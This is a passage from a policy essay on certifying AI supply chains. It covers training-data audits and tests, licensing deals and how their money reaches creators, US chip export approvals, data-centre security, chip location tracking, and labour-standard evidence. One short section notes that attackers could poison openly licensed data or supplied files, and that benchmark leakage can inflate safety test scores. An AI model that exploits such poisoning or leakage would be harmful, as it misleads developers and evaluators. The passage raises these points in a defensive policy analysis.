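A developer can publish a summary of its model's training data, as EU law now requires for general-purpose models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five such summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The paper found none from the leading developers as of March 2026. If small research teams can produce a good summary, the large companies could too. But the developer writes the summary, so readers cannot use it to find a source that the developer left out.

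An auditor with access to the company can go further. The developer could compute a hash for each training file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The auditor would match these against the hashes of licensed files, then trace a random sample back to signed contracts. This would show whether the listed files were licensed. To check whether the list was complete, the auditor would also need evidence from the training run itself, perhaps obtained by repeating parts of it, as Chan and colleagues proposed for their data trust.

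Outsiders who have only the finished model can use several kinds of test.

**Extraction** means giving a model the start of a text and checking whether the model continues it word for word. If it reproduces a long, obscure passage exactly, it almost certainly trained on a copy. But the test can't show where the copy came from. A model that reproduces a newspaper article could have learned it from a licensed archive, a pirate site or a blog that quoted it.

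**Membership inference** relies on a model's tendency to predict text it trained on better than similar text it didn't train on. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of the articles that a model trained on and 5 percent of those it didn't. If the model trained on 1,000 of 100,000 suspected articles, the test correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 4,950, so only about 14 percent of the flagged articles were in the training data.

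The test is more useful for a whole archive. If it flags 70 percent of a publisher's articles and only 5 percent of comparable articles that the model never saw, chance is not a plausible explanation. Comparable articles are hard to find. Articles published after the model was trained are certainly new to it, but they also cover new events, which makes them less predictable anyway.

A publisher can use **planted text** to test whether a model was trained on its work. The publisher writes 1,000 versions of a sentence that differ only in a random number, publishes one, and keeps the rest secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published version has a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability. The test works only if the publisher planted the sentence before the developer collected the data, and if the model retained some trace of it.

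All these tests can catch a developer that used a particular source without permission. They cannot prove that the developer used no unlicensed data, which is what Fairly Trained certifies, because nobody can test for every text, song and image it might have taken. Negative results are also weak evidence, since a model may have trained on a text without memorising it, or the developer may have blocked the model from reproducing text.

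Other tests examine data before training. A licensed music collection may contain songs generated with an unlicensed AI, which would break Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data. The risk is considerable, as the streaming service Deezer said in April 2026 that more than 44 percent of the music uploaded to it each day was fully AI-generated. In a 2025 study that Music Business Worldwide describes, one commercial detector wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of human recordings as AI. Changing a file's sampling rate, which takes seconds, could also reverse the detector's result. RTM Audio, a start-up, reports that a newer detector wrongly flagged only 5 of 8,236 recordings in the company's own tests. At these rates, the first detector would wrongly flag 4,700 of 100,000 human recordings, and the second about 60.

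### Licensed data can still be unsafe

Whether a developer has permission to train on data is separate from whether training on it is safe. A scientific publisher can lawfully license a paper that explains how to make a virus more dangerous, and training on that paper may make a model more useful to a terrorist. Training on a pirated romance novel may infringe the author's copyright, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

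Fairly Trained's published requirements cover rights and records, and include no test for poisoned or harmful data. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its text carries an open licence, so an attacker could insert misleading passages into data that would meet these requirements. If a company buys songs or images from anyone who signs a contract, an attacker can sign one too and supply altered files.

Licensed data can also make a model look better than it is. A collection of exam questions may overlap with the questions researchers use to test models, a problem that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call benchmark leakage. A model could then do well on a safety test only because it had already seen the answers.

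The record-keeping rule has a safety benefit. If someone discovers that a dataset contains sabotaged material, a developer with good records can identify the models trained on it and retrain them. A developer that scraped the same material from many websites may not know which models to check. The benefit comes from the records rather than the licence, so a safety certificate could require records for scraped data too.

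### What developers pay

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's 2025 study, revised in August 2026, is still the broadest account of prices. Both authors work at Open Data Labs, a company with an interest in data markets. The study's finding that current deals leave creators out suits the company, though most of the deals it covers are public enough for others to check.

They collected deals from 2020 to 2025 using public announcements, company filings and media reports. One chart covers 78 deals and a more detailed table covers 24. They describe the sample as incomplete but representative, which is hard to establish when most deals are secret. The sample could be biased in either direction, because small payments to individual creators rarely make the news, while companies that pay creators well have a reason to announce it.

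Their five pricing mechanisms differ in what the developer is paying for.

| Mechanism | What the developer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, track, image or minute of video | Freepik images, 2 to 4 cents each; unpublished video, $1 to $4 a minute |
| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole collection for a set time | *New York Times* to Amazon, $20–25 million a year |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Annotation by Scale AI |
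| Commission | New data made to order | Experts hired through Mercor, which has annual revenue of about $450 million |
| Open commons | Nothing, because public bodies or volunteers fund the data | Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web |

Free data limit what sellers can charge, because a developer won't pay much for ordinary web text that closely resembles what Common Crawl gives away. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe an implicit exchange, in which people use a free service under terms that let the company sell what they write.

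Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that only 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators, but their conclusion that the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries is too strong. The detailed table marks eight entries as paying creators, one of which is a court settlement, and nine as not paying them. In the other seven, payment was unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. Excluding the settlement, 7 of the 16 deals with a clear answer paid creators. The 24 also include two corporate transactions that are not really sales of training data, Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI and Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica.

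Publishers have continued to sign deals in 2026. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 by late November, though both parties had confirmed only a minority of them. In March, News Corp agreed to let Meta train on its US and UK content for three years, for up to $50 million a year (TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*). Meta also signed a deal with Newsmax that includes training (MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax*, 2026). Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI through a commercial deal.

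The Meta deal also casts doubt on an entry in the 2025 study, which lists News Corp's earlier agreement with OpenAI as exclusive and suggests that exclusivity raised the price. Even if that agreement was exclusive in some respect, News Corp could still sell much of the same journalism to a competitor. Together the two deals could bring News Corp about $100 million a year.

### Four ways to divide the money

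| Seller and buyer | Payment | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins to Microsoft | $5,000 per book | Half, or $2,500 |
| *Le Monde* to OpenAI and Perplexity | Undisclosed | 25 percent, to journalists |
| News Corp to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, in cash and credits | None |
| Reddit to Google | About $60 million a year | None |

News Corp owns HarperCollins, so the same parent company gives authors half the money and journalists nothing. The likely reason is that authors usually keep the copyright in their books, while the work of staff journalists generally belongs to their employer. A publisher therefore needs an author's agreement unless their contract already covers AI training.

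News Corp's deal with OpenAI covers *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *The Australian*, among others (Axios, *News Corp. strikes content licensing deal with OpenAI*, 2024). About a week after the deal was announced, the *Journal* laid off more staff (Michigan Public, *'Wall Street Journal' layoffs continue, despite lucrative AI deal and record profits*, 2024). The deal may not have caused the layoffs, but it evidently did not prevent them. In Australia, News Corp journalists accepted a 6 percent pay rise over two years, with no compensation for AI deals (Capital Brief, *News Corp staff accept 6% pay rise without new AI protections*).

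Union agreements like *Le Monde*'s are spreading through the French press, according to *In France, AI profits go to reporters*, a newsletter from NewsGuild, a North American journalists' union. If News Corp shared the OpenAI money on the same terms, and the credits were worth as much as cash, its journalists would receive about $12.5 million a year, or $2,500 each if divided among 5,000 people.

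Reddit's users are in a weaker position because there are so many of them. If Reddit divided half of Google's $60 million among 50 million contributors, each would get 60 cents a year. Users might benefit more from a fund that paid for moderators or better tools. They gave Reddit permission only by accepting its terms of service. A developer that bought their posts from Reddit might still meet Fairly Trained's standard.

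### From a developer's payment to a musician

The terms published by LANDR, a Canadian music distributor, show how a payment could reach a creator. LANDR (2026) calls its programme "Fair Trade AI", but this is a brand name and not a certificate, because LANDR runs the programme and sets the terms itself. More than 30,000 artists have chosen to take part. When LANDR licenses their music to an AI developer, it pays them 25 percent of its net revenue, shared according to the number of tracks each contributed. In July 2026 it also offered an advance of $5 per track, which it presumably recoups from the artist's share.

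Suppose LANDR licenses a collection of 100,000 tracks, every artist has taken the advance, and LANDR's costs use up 10 percent of what developers pay. An artist with 20 tracks has already received $100.

| Total paid by developers | LANDR's net revenue | Artists' 25 percent | Received by all artists | Received for 20 tracks | Artists' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $900,000 | $225,000 | $500,000 | $100 | 50% |
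| $2 million | $1.8 million | $450,000 | $500,000 | $100 | 25% |
| $10 million | $9 million | $2.25 million | $2.25 million | $450 | 22.5% |

The advance protects artists if the collection sells badly, because LANDR bears the loss. If it sells well, artists' share of the revenue settles at 22.5 percent. At $2 per track, near the top of the range that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report for independent music, each licence would earn the artist 45 cents. LANDR would have to license the same track 12 times before the artist received more than the advance.

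Artists who take the advance can't leave until LANDR has recouped it or 24 months have passed, unless they repay the balance. Even then, they can withdraw only from future datasets.

Dividing the money by track count is simple, but it pays the same for a carefully produced song as for a 30-second loop. This gives musicians with unusually valuable recordings a reason to stay out, as sellers of good cars do in Akerlof's lemons model, and gives anyone who can produce tracks quickly a reason to join. AI-generated tracks are the quickest to make, so LANDR needs a reliable way to exclude them. Paying by use or by measured usefulness would reduce this problem, but it is extremely hard to work out how much each of millions of sources contributed to a model.

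### Intermediaries and collective terms

Critics of licensing argue that it mostly enriches companies that already control other people's work. The News Corp and Reddit deals support this argument, as do the many secret contracts that prevent outsiders from seeing how the money is split. The people who made the work can receive nothing even when the market for licences is strong. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list kept by a rights-holders' group, presents the growing number of deals as proof of a strong market.

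But intermediaries do provide a service. If it cost a developer $100 to negotiate with each of LANDR's 30,000 artists, the developer would spend $3 million before paying for any music. A company that gathers the tracks, checks the rights and signs one contract saves the developer most of that, and will expect to be paid for it. It is therefore more reasonable to object to the size of the company's share than to its taking one.

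Giving each creator a right to refuse would not be enough to change that share. Chan and colleagues argue that one person who withholds data has almost no bargaining power, because a few items make no real difference to a model. A union or collecting society that can withhold a whole newspaper's archive, or most of a country's recorded music, has much more. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* likewise argues that negotiating one by one makes it harder for publishers to demand better terms together.

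Collective bargaining doesn't always succeed. The union at *The New York Times* has been seeking a share of AI licensing revenue, according to CJR, while *Le Monde*'s journalists already have one. Staff agreements may also leave out freelancers and former employees whose articles are in the archive. A publisher that must give its journalists 25 percent of its AI revenue can recover some of the cost by offering smaller pay rises, much as the annotation company in the earlier example cut base pay when workers received a premium.

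In most known cases where creators receive a substantial share of licence fees, either the intermediary needed a right from them or a union was strong enough to demand payment. Fairly Trained's certificate gives creators neither such a right nor a stronger union, but it could help unions and authors' groups compare publishers' terms if it required holders to disclose what share of each licence fee reaches creators. Developers would first have to obtain those figures from publishers, many of which have kept them secret.

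## Approval schemes for data centres and chips

The main benefit of a certificate for computing power is access to chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. In many countries, a data centre can get them only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, grants the exporter a licence. An operator that the US government has approved in advance can get the chips without this licence. Approval brings no set price premium, but the operator may be able to charge customers more if competitors can't get the same chips.

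Access to chips can also give operators a reason to fund security that their customers won't pay for. In the earlier example, a data centre operator turned down a $4 million upgrade because it was worth only $3 million to the developer renting the space. The operator would have gone ahead if the upgrade had also been a condition of buying chips that would earn it another $2 million a year.

### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

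In October 2024 BIS extended an older scheme for trusted importers in China and India to data centres. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), operators could seek approval for data centres in countries where advanced chips needed an export licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The host country's government had to give assurances that the operator would use the technology safely.

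Applicants had to name their current and potential customers, disclose dealings with blacklisted organisations, and explain how they controlled access to their buildings and networks. Once admitted, they would have to let US officials inspect the site. They would also report twice a year on their chips, their customers and how they were using the computing power.

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed applications together. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* required them to agree unanimously to admit an applicant, but let a majority remove one after admission. They had 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Giving every department a veto lowers the chance of admitting a dangerous data centre but also means turning away more safe ones.

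BIS published detailed requirements in January 2025, in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

| Area | Examples of what an operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Physical security | Have no windows in core server areas; keep guards on patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Cybersecurity | Meet the controls behind FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services; store the most advanced models on dedicated devices |
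| Personnel | Vet everyone with access; exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country |
| Ownership | Show that no embargoed country could influence the company |
| Human rights | Have a good record or a credible plan; prevent use for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection |

Some of the cybersecurity rules dealt with theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If a connection was fast enough to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. For one terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, less than most video calls use.

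An accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that the data centre met the main security controls. The operator would presumably have chosen and paid the assessor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the ordinary system there. BIS could also inspect records and buildings itself, which would have given some protection if the assessor was lenient. The yearly assessment did not cover human rights, so a promise not to assist unlawful surveillance would have depended largely on the operator's own monitoring.

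In return, exporters could ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, as BIS explained in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). The saving in paperwork is small. When BIS loosened its rules for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, it estimated in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that about 50 fewer licence applications a year would save 25 hours of work and $950. Installing chips sooner can be worth far more. For example, an operator that could rent out 10,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each would collect an extra $88 million before costs if approval got them installed six months sooner.

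A broader export rule, also from January 2025, would have made approval more valuable. It capped the total computing power that dozens of countries could import without approval. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a company with "national" approval could get more than six times its country's whole allowance. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a "universal" approval, which let US and allied companies build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

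BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

No data centre is publicly known to have received the Validated End-User approval, although BIS had said it would name each one in its regulations. In December 2024, two months after the programme began, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the US government had cleared chips for an obvious candidate, a facility in the UAE that Microsoft was working on with the Emirati company G42. Instead of the approval, Microsoft received an ordinary export licence, which required it to keep certain personnel out of the building. A licence can therefore impose some of the same security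 conditions as a certificate. Because the programme had no known participants, it left no evidence on what its requirements cost or whether they prevented any thefts.

### The approvals in the November 2026 rule

An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The remaining approvals depend more on a company's identity than on how well it secures its data centres.

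The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with a US parent company. Suppliers using the exemption must report monthly who received the chips and how many (National Law Review, 2026). A poorly guarded American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips without the licence that a well-guarded Malaysian-owned one would need. American ownership may be a reasonable guide to the risk of smuggling, since US courts can punish the parent company, but it is little help in judging whether a hacker could steal a model.

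For the **United Arab Emirates**, the US government names the organisations that can receive chips without a licence. The Federal Register rule of July 2026 lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and covers Emirati government agencies. It also lists two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, but they must become American companies or apply again by 6 April 2027 to keep their status. The November rule keeps an exception for approved organisations.

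Other companies in the UAE can apply, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. They consider the applicant's compliance record alongside US security and foreign policy interests. The rule sets no detailed security standard like the one for data centres, so this approval is closer to a government permit than to a certificate.

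Most **chip designers** pay a separate manufacturer, such as TSMC, to make their chips. They need approval because a front company could order chips the same way for a restricted customer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave manufacturers ways to check for this, and the November rule tightens those checks. A manufacturer now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised".

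In 2025, BIS's list of approved designers included AMD, Apple, Boeing and Intel. Only designers based in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, can qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers can't qualify, so those without approval face immediate disruption. As in the UAE, holders receive no premium but can get their chips without a licence.

The government can also be a lenient certifier. A January rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to certify that the buyer has "sufficient security procedures" and an independent tester in the United States to verify the chip's performance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and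 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the most advanced chip it is allowed to sell there.

Approving a data centre's owner also doesn't show who is renting the chips. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if it won't tell them, BIS presumes the exporters know of a violation.

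WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because BIS previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

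### How a chip can show where it is

BIS has few inspectors, and smugglers often send chips on to China after a legal import into a third country. Location verification would let a chip provide evidence of where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, which works roughly as follows:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
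2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because it doesn't know the number, and no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, then

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

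A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within that time is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in a vacuum, which would cut the maximum distance to 1,000 km, but a faster radio link can't be ruled out.

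A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be congested. Servers also have to be close to any data centre that is near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip was not in China only if the reply took under a millisecond, which leaves little time for ordinary delays.

A successful test shows that a device holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't show who was using the chip, what for, or how well the building was guarded. If somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device, the test will locate that device instead.

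A chip's failure to respond is also ambiguous. Suppose 100,000 chips are where they should be, but 1 percent of them fail to respond in a given month because of faults or maintenance. If smugglers have taken another 200 chips offline, only one in six unresponsive chips was smuggled. Inspectors would do better to look for large groups of chips that stopped responding at the same time.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining these signals with physical inspections. It finds that tracking would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that tracking's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

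CSET calls the cost of tracking feasible but "non-trivial". Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates tracking would require 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, plus less than $1 million for a software update. Together, the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about 4 percent of the value of the servers that Greg Lui allegedly sent to China. Whether tracking is worth the money depends on how much smuggling it would stop, which nobody has measured.

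### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it became law, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

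The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods, including timed signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need not be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal background, but the concern is plausible because surprise rechecks were part of the package that made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment.

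Supporters come from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China's AI capabilities rely heavily on American technology and illegal purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, has since said that Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

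Chipmakers have a stronger argument that foreign customers could lose trust in their products. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and other foreign customers might prefer Huawei's if they saw American ones as surveillance devices. For now, Huawei's weaker and scarcer chips limit that risk.

Nvidia's recent conduct also undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November it said that foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the system covers more than 100,000 chips. That is small beside Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring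 software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was a poor defence against smuggling when Nvidia introduced it, because operators could decline it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Partner status is the nearest thing to a private certificate for compute, but Nvidia both grants it and sells the chips, so it loses revenue if it turns away a large customer.

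The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation because it is suspected of diverting chips to China, shows the limits of both the seller's checks and location tracking. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called its dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said that Nvidia had counted every chip there. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, on its trade blacklist. Even if Nvidia's count was right, a restricted company could have been using the chips from abroad. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes the same point about Fleet Intelligence, and adds that Nvidia has given no deadline for installing it.

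### Voluntary security standards

Export rules don't protect models in data centres inside the United States, where operators don't need permission to buy chips. Those operators can choose a security standard to follow. The best-known one for AI is in the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). It defines five security levels by the attacker a company could probably stop, from an amateur at the lowest to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states at the highest. A company can use the levels to plan its defences, but RAND doesn't inspect anyone or issue certificates.

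General certificates are more common. A cloud provider that wants FedRAMP High, for example, pays an accredited assessor to test its service, and the US government decides whether to authorise it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have this status for some of their services. It qualifies them to sell to government agencies, but again with no set premium. FedRAMP was designed to protect government data, and BIS added rules for model weights when it used the standard for foreign data centres.

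Little public evidence exists on what it would cost to bring an AI data centre up to RAND's higher security levels, or on how many data centres have reached them. Companies have some reason to keep this information private, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. An independent certifier could confirm a data centre's level without revealing those details.

### A certificate with a market price

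Data centre operators also buy renewable electricity certificates, which have a market price. A wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the power. A company that buys enough certificates can say that it runs on renewable electricity, even if its data centre draws power from a grid that burns gas. A registry records who owns each certificate, and the generator receives the sale price minus any broker's fee.

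Money spent on certificates seems to add little clean supply. Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014), in *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, modelled the finances of American wind projects and found that voluntary certificate sales had probably not changed decisions to build them. A 100-megawatt wind farm, for example, might generate about 307,000 megawatt-hours a year. If electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour and a certificate for $1, the farm earns $12.3 million from power and $307,000 from certificates. An investor would rarely build it for an extra 2.5 percent in revenue, particularly if the certificate price could fall the next year.

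The certificates can still make a company look much cleaner. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies that had reported a combined fall of about 30 percent in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. Without the certificates, the fall was about 10 percent. The lower figure assumes that certificates cause no real reduction in emissions, which the study took from earlier research and did not test. A long-term contract to buy power from a planned wind farm is more likely to add supply, because it gives the wind farm a predictable income that lenders can lend against.

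A premium for secure computing could fail in the same way if it went to data centres that were already secure. Suppose developers want 10,000 certified chips and existing secure data centres have 50,000. Those data centres could meet all of that demand without any data centre improving its security. An access rule is more demanding because an insecure data centre gets no chips until it improves.

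### Who gains from approval

Approved operators gain most when chips are scarce and their competitors have to wait. The advantage shrinks when demand falls, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports some signs of weaker demand for the most advanced chips in the Gulf. Chip sellers gain customers whom they can supply without delay. The US government gains information about foreign data centres and bargaining power over their owners. It has used that power not only for security but also to press G42 and Core42 to become American companies, which doesn't in itself improve the physical security of their data centres.

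The public gains if approval prevents thefts or keeps chips away from people who would misuse them. The January 2025 requirements might have done so, since they dealt with the ways thieves could copy a model. The current exemptions for American companies offer less assurance.

Critics can fairly say that approval schemes protect large companies. Suppose that meeting a strict standard costs $10 million a year whatever the size of the data centre. An operator renting out 1,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each would take in $17.5 million a year and spend 57 percent of it on compliance. One with 100,000 chips would spend 0.6 percent. Large cloud providers also have lawyers who know the export rules, and are already known to officials.

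A stolen model is equally dangerous whether it came from a small data centre or a large one, so small operators that host models worth stealing shouldn't get an easier test. Small operators that host nothing dangerous could get one, with stricter checks on who rents their chips.

The charge of protectionism is stronger against the exemptions based on nationality. A small Malaysian operator can hire guards and encrypt its disks, but it can't easily become a subsidiary of an American company. BIS could answer much of the objection by letting any operator in Malaysia or the UAE qualify through an independent inspection against a published standard, and by holding American-owned data centres there to the same standard.

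## Measured effects of the alternatives

A government can withhold chips from a data centre until it improves its security. The remedies for underpaid annotators and unlicensed training data are less direct. Wage floors, public campaigns and buyers' rules for suppliers have track records in factories but not at annotation companies. The European Union's due diligence duty won't apply until 2029. Authors have already started receiving money from a lawsuit over pirated books.

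### Wage floors and public campaigns

In the one-employer annotation example, a legal wage floor raised both pay and employment until it exceeded what the work was worth. *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration* (Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in US retail. Minimum wage rises reduced employment where many employers competed for workers. The losses shrank as competition weakened, and employment seemed to rise where it was weakest.

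During the 1990s, activists campaigned against sweatshops in Indonesia that made clothes and shoes for foreign brands. The minimum wage also rose sharply in that decade, which makes the campaigns' effect on wages harder to measure. In *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) tried to isolate that effect by comparing wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries before and after the campaigns began. If, for example, wages rose by 80 percent at targeted plants and by 50 percent at similar plants elsewhere, the estimated effect would be the extra 30 percentage points. That estimate would be wrong if the targeted plants were going to raise wages faster anyway.

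Harrison and Scorse found that the campaigns led to large real wage increases, but also reduced investment and profits and made smaller plants more likely to close. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), an earlier version of the research, estimated that the campaigns and the minimum wage together raised unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants by 50 percent, so the campaigns account for only part of that increase.

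*Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) reports that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment in manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns, however, had no significant effect on employment in textiles, footwear and clothing, because surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the closures. Growing demand for their products must have helped.

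The job losses are consistent with the theory of monopsony. If employers pay 12 percent less than work is worth, the general estimate cited earlier, a wage floor can raise pay by about 14 percent before the work costs more than it brings in. A larger increase can destroy jobs even where employers have been holding wages down. At the level of employer power estimated for Mechanical Turk, a floor could raise pay much further before reaching that point, but no study has tested one there.

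Campaigns against AI developers could work in much the same way, since the best-known companies have reputations to protect. But Harrison and Scorse concluded that activism probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia, and a developer can move an annotation contract much faster than a shoe company can move a factory. Annotation companies could also close, as some plants did. A small one with a single client might not survive a year of higher wages and flat revenue, even if a large one could.

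### Buyers' rules for their suppliers

Multinational companies often require their suppliers to meet minimum standards on pay and working conditions. Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues studied such requirements in Costa Rica in *Responsible Sourcing?* (2022). In their model, the requirements can raise or lower welfare, depending partly on why the multinational imposes them. For example, if its customers will pay more for goods made under better conditions, some of that money could cover suppliers' higher costs. A multinational that only wants to avoid criticism may leave suppliers to absorb those costs.

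Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found that the affected suppliers lost sales and cut jobs when multinationals introduced the rules. These suppliers raised the salaries of workers who had been on low pay, but low-paid workers became a smaller share of their staff. The researchers then used these estimates in a model of the whole economy. In the model, the workers who had been employed at the affected suppliers, about a third of Costa Rica's low-wage workers, gained significantly. Most low-wage workers lost, because the rules indirectly lowered their wages and raised the prices they paid.

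For example, suppose there are 300 low-wage workers. The 100 at affected suppliers each gain $12 a month, while the other 200 each lose $4 a month because more people are competing for their jobs and goods cost more. Total gains of $1,200 exceed total losses of $800, but two thirds of the workers are worse off. An auditor who visited only the affected suppliers would not see the losses.

The changes at suppliers are direct estimates, while the losses elsewhere depend on the model's assumptions about how wages and prices adjust. Data work is probably too small a part of any country's economy to move consumer prices much. The effect on other annotators is more plausible, because if certified vendors stopped hiring inexperienced people, more of those people would look for work at uncertified vendors.

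A trial in Bangladesh had better results, at least in some factories. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had neglected this. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 multinational clothing companies to enforce the rule at 41 suppliers, randomly chosen from the 84 garment factories in the trial. J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh* lists the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of clothing brands, among the partners.

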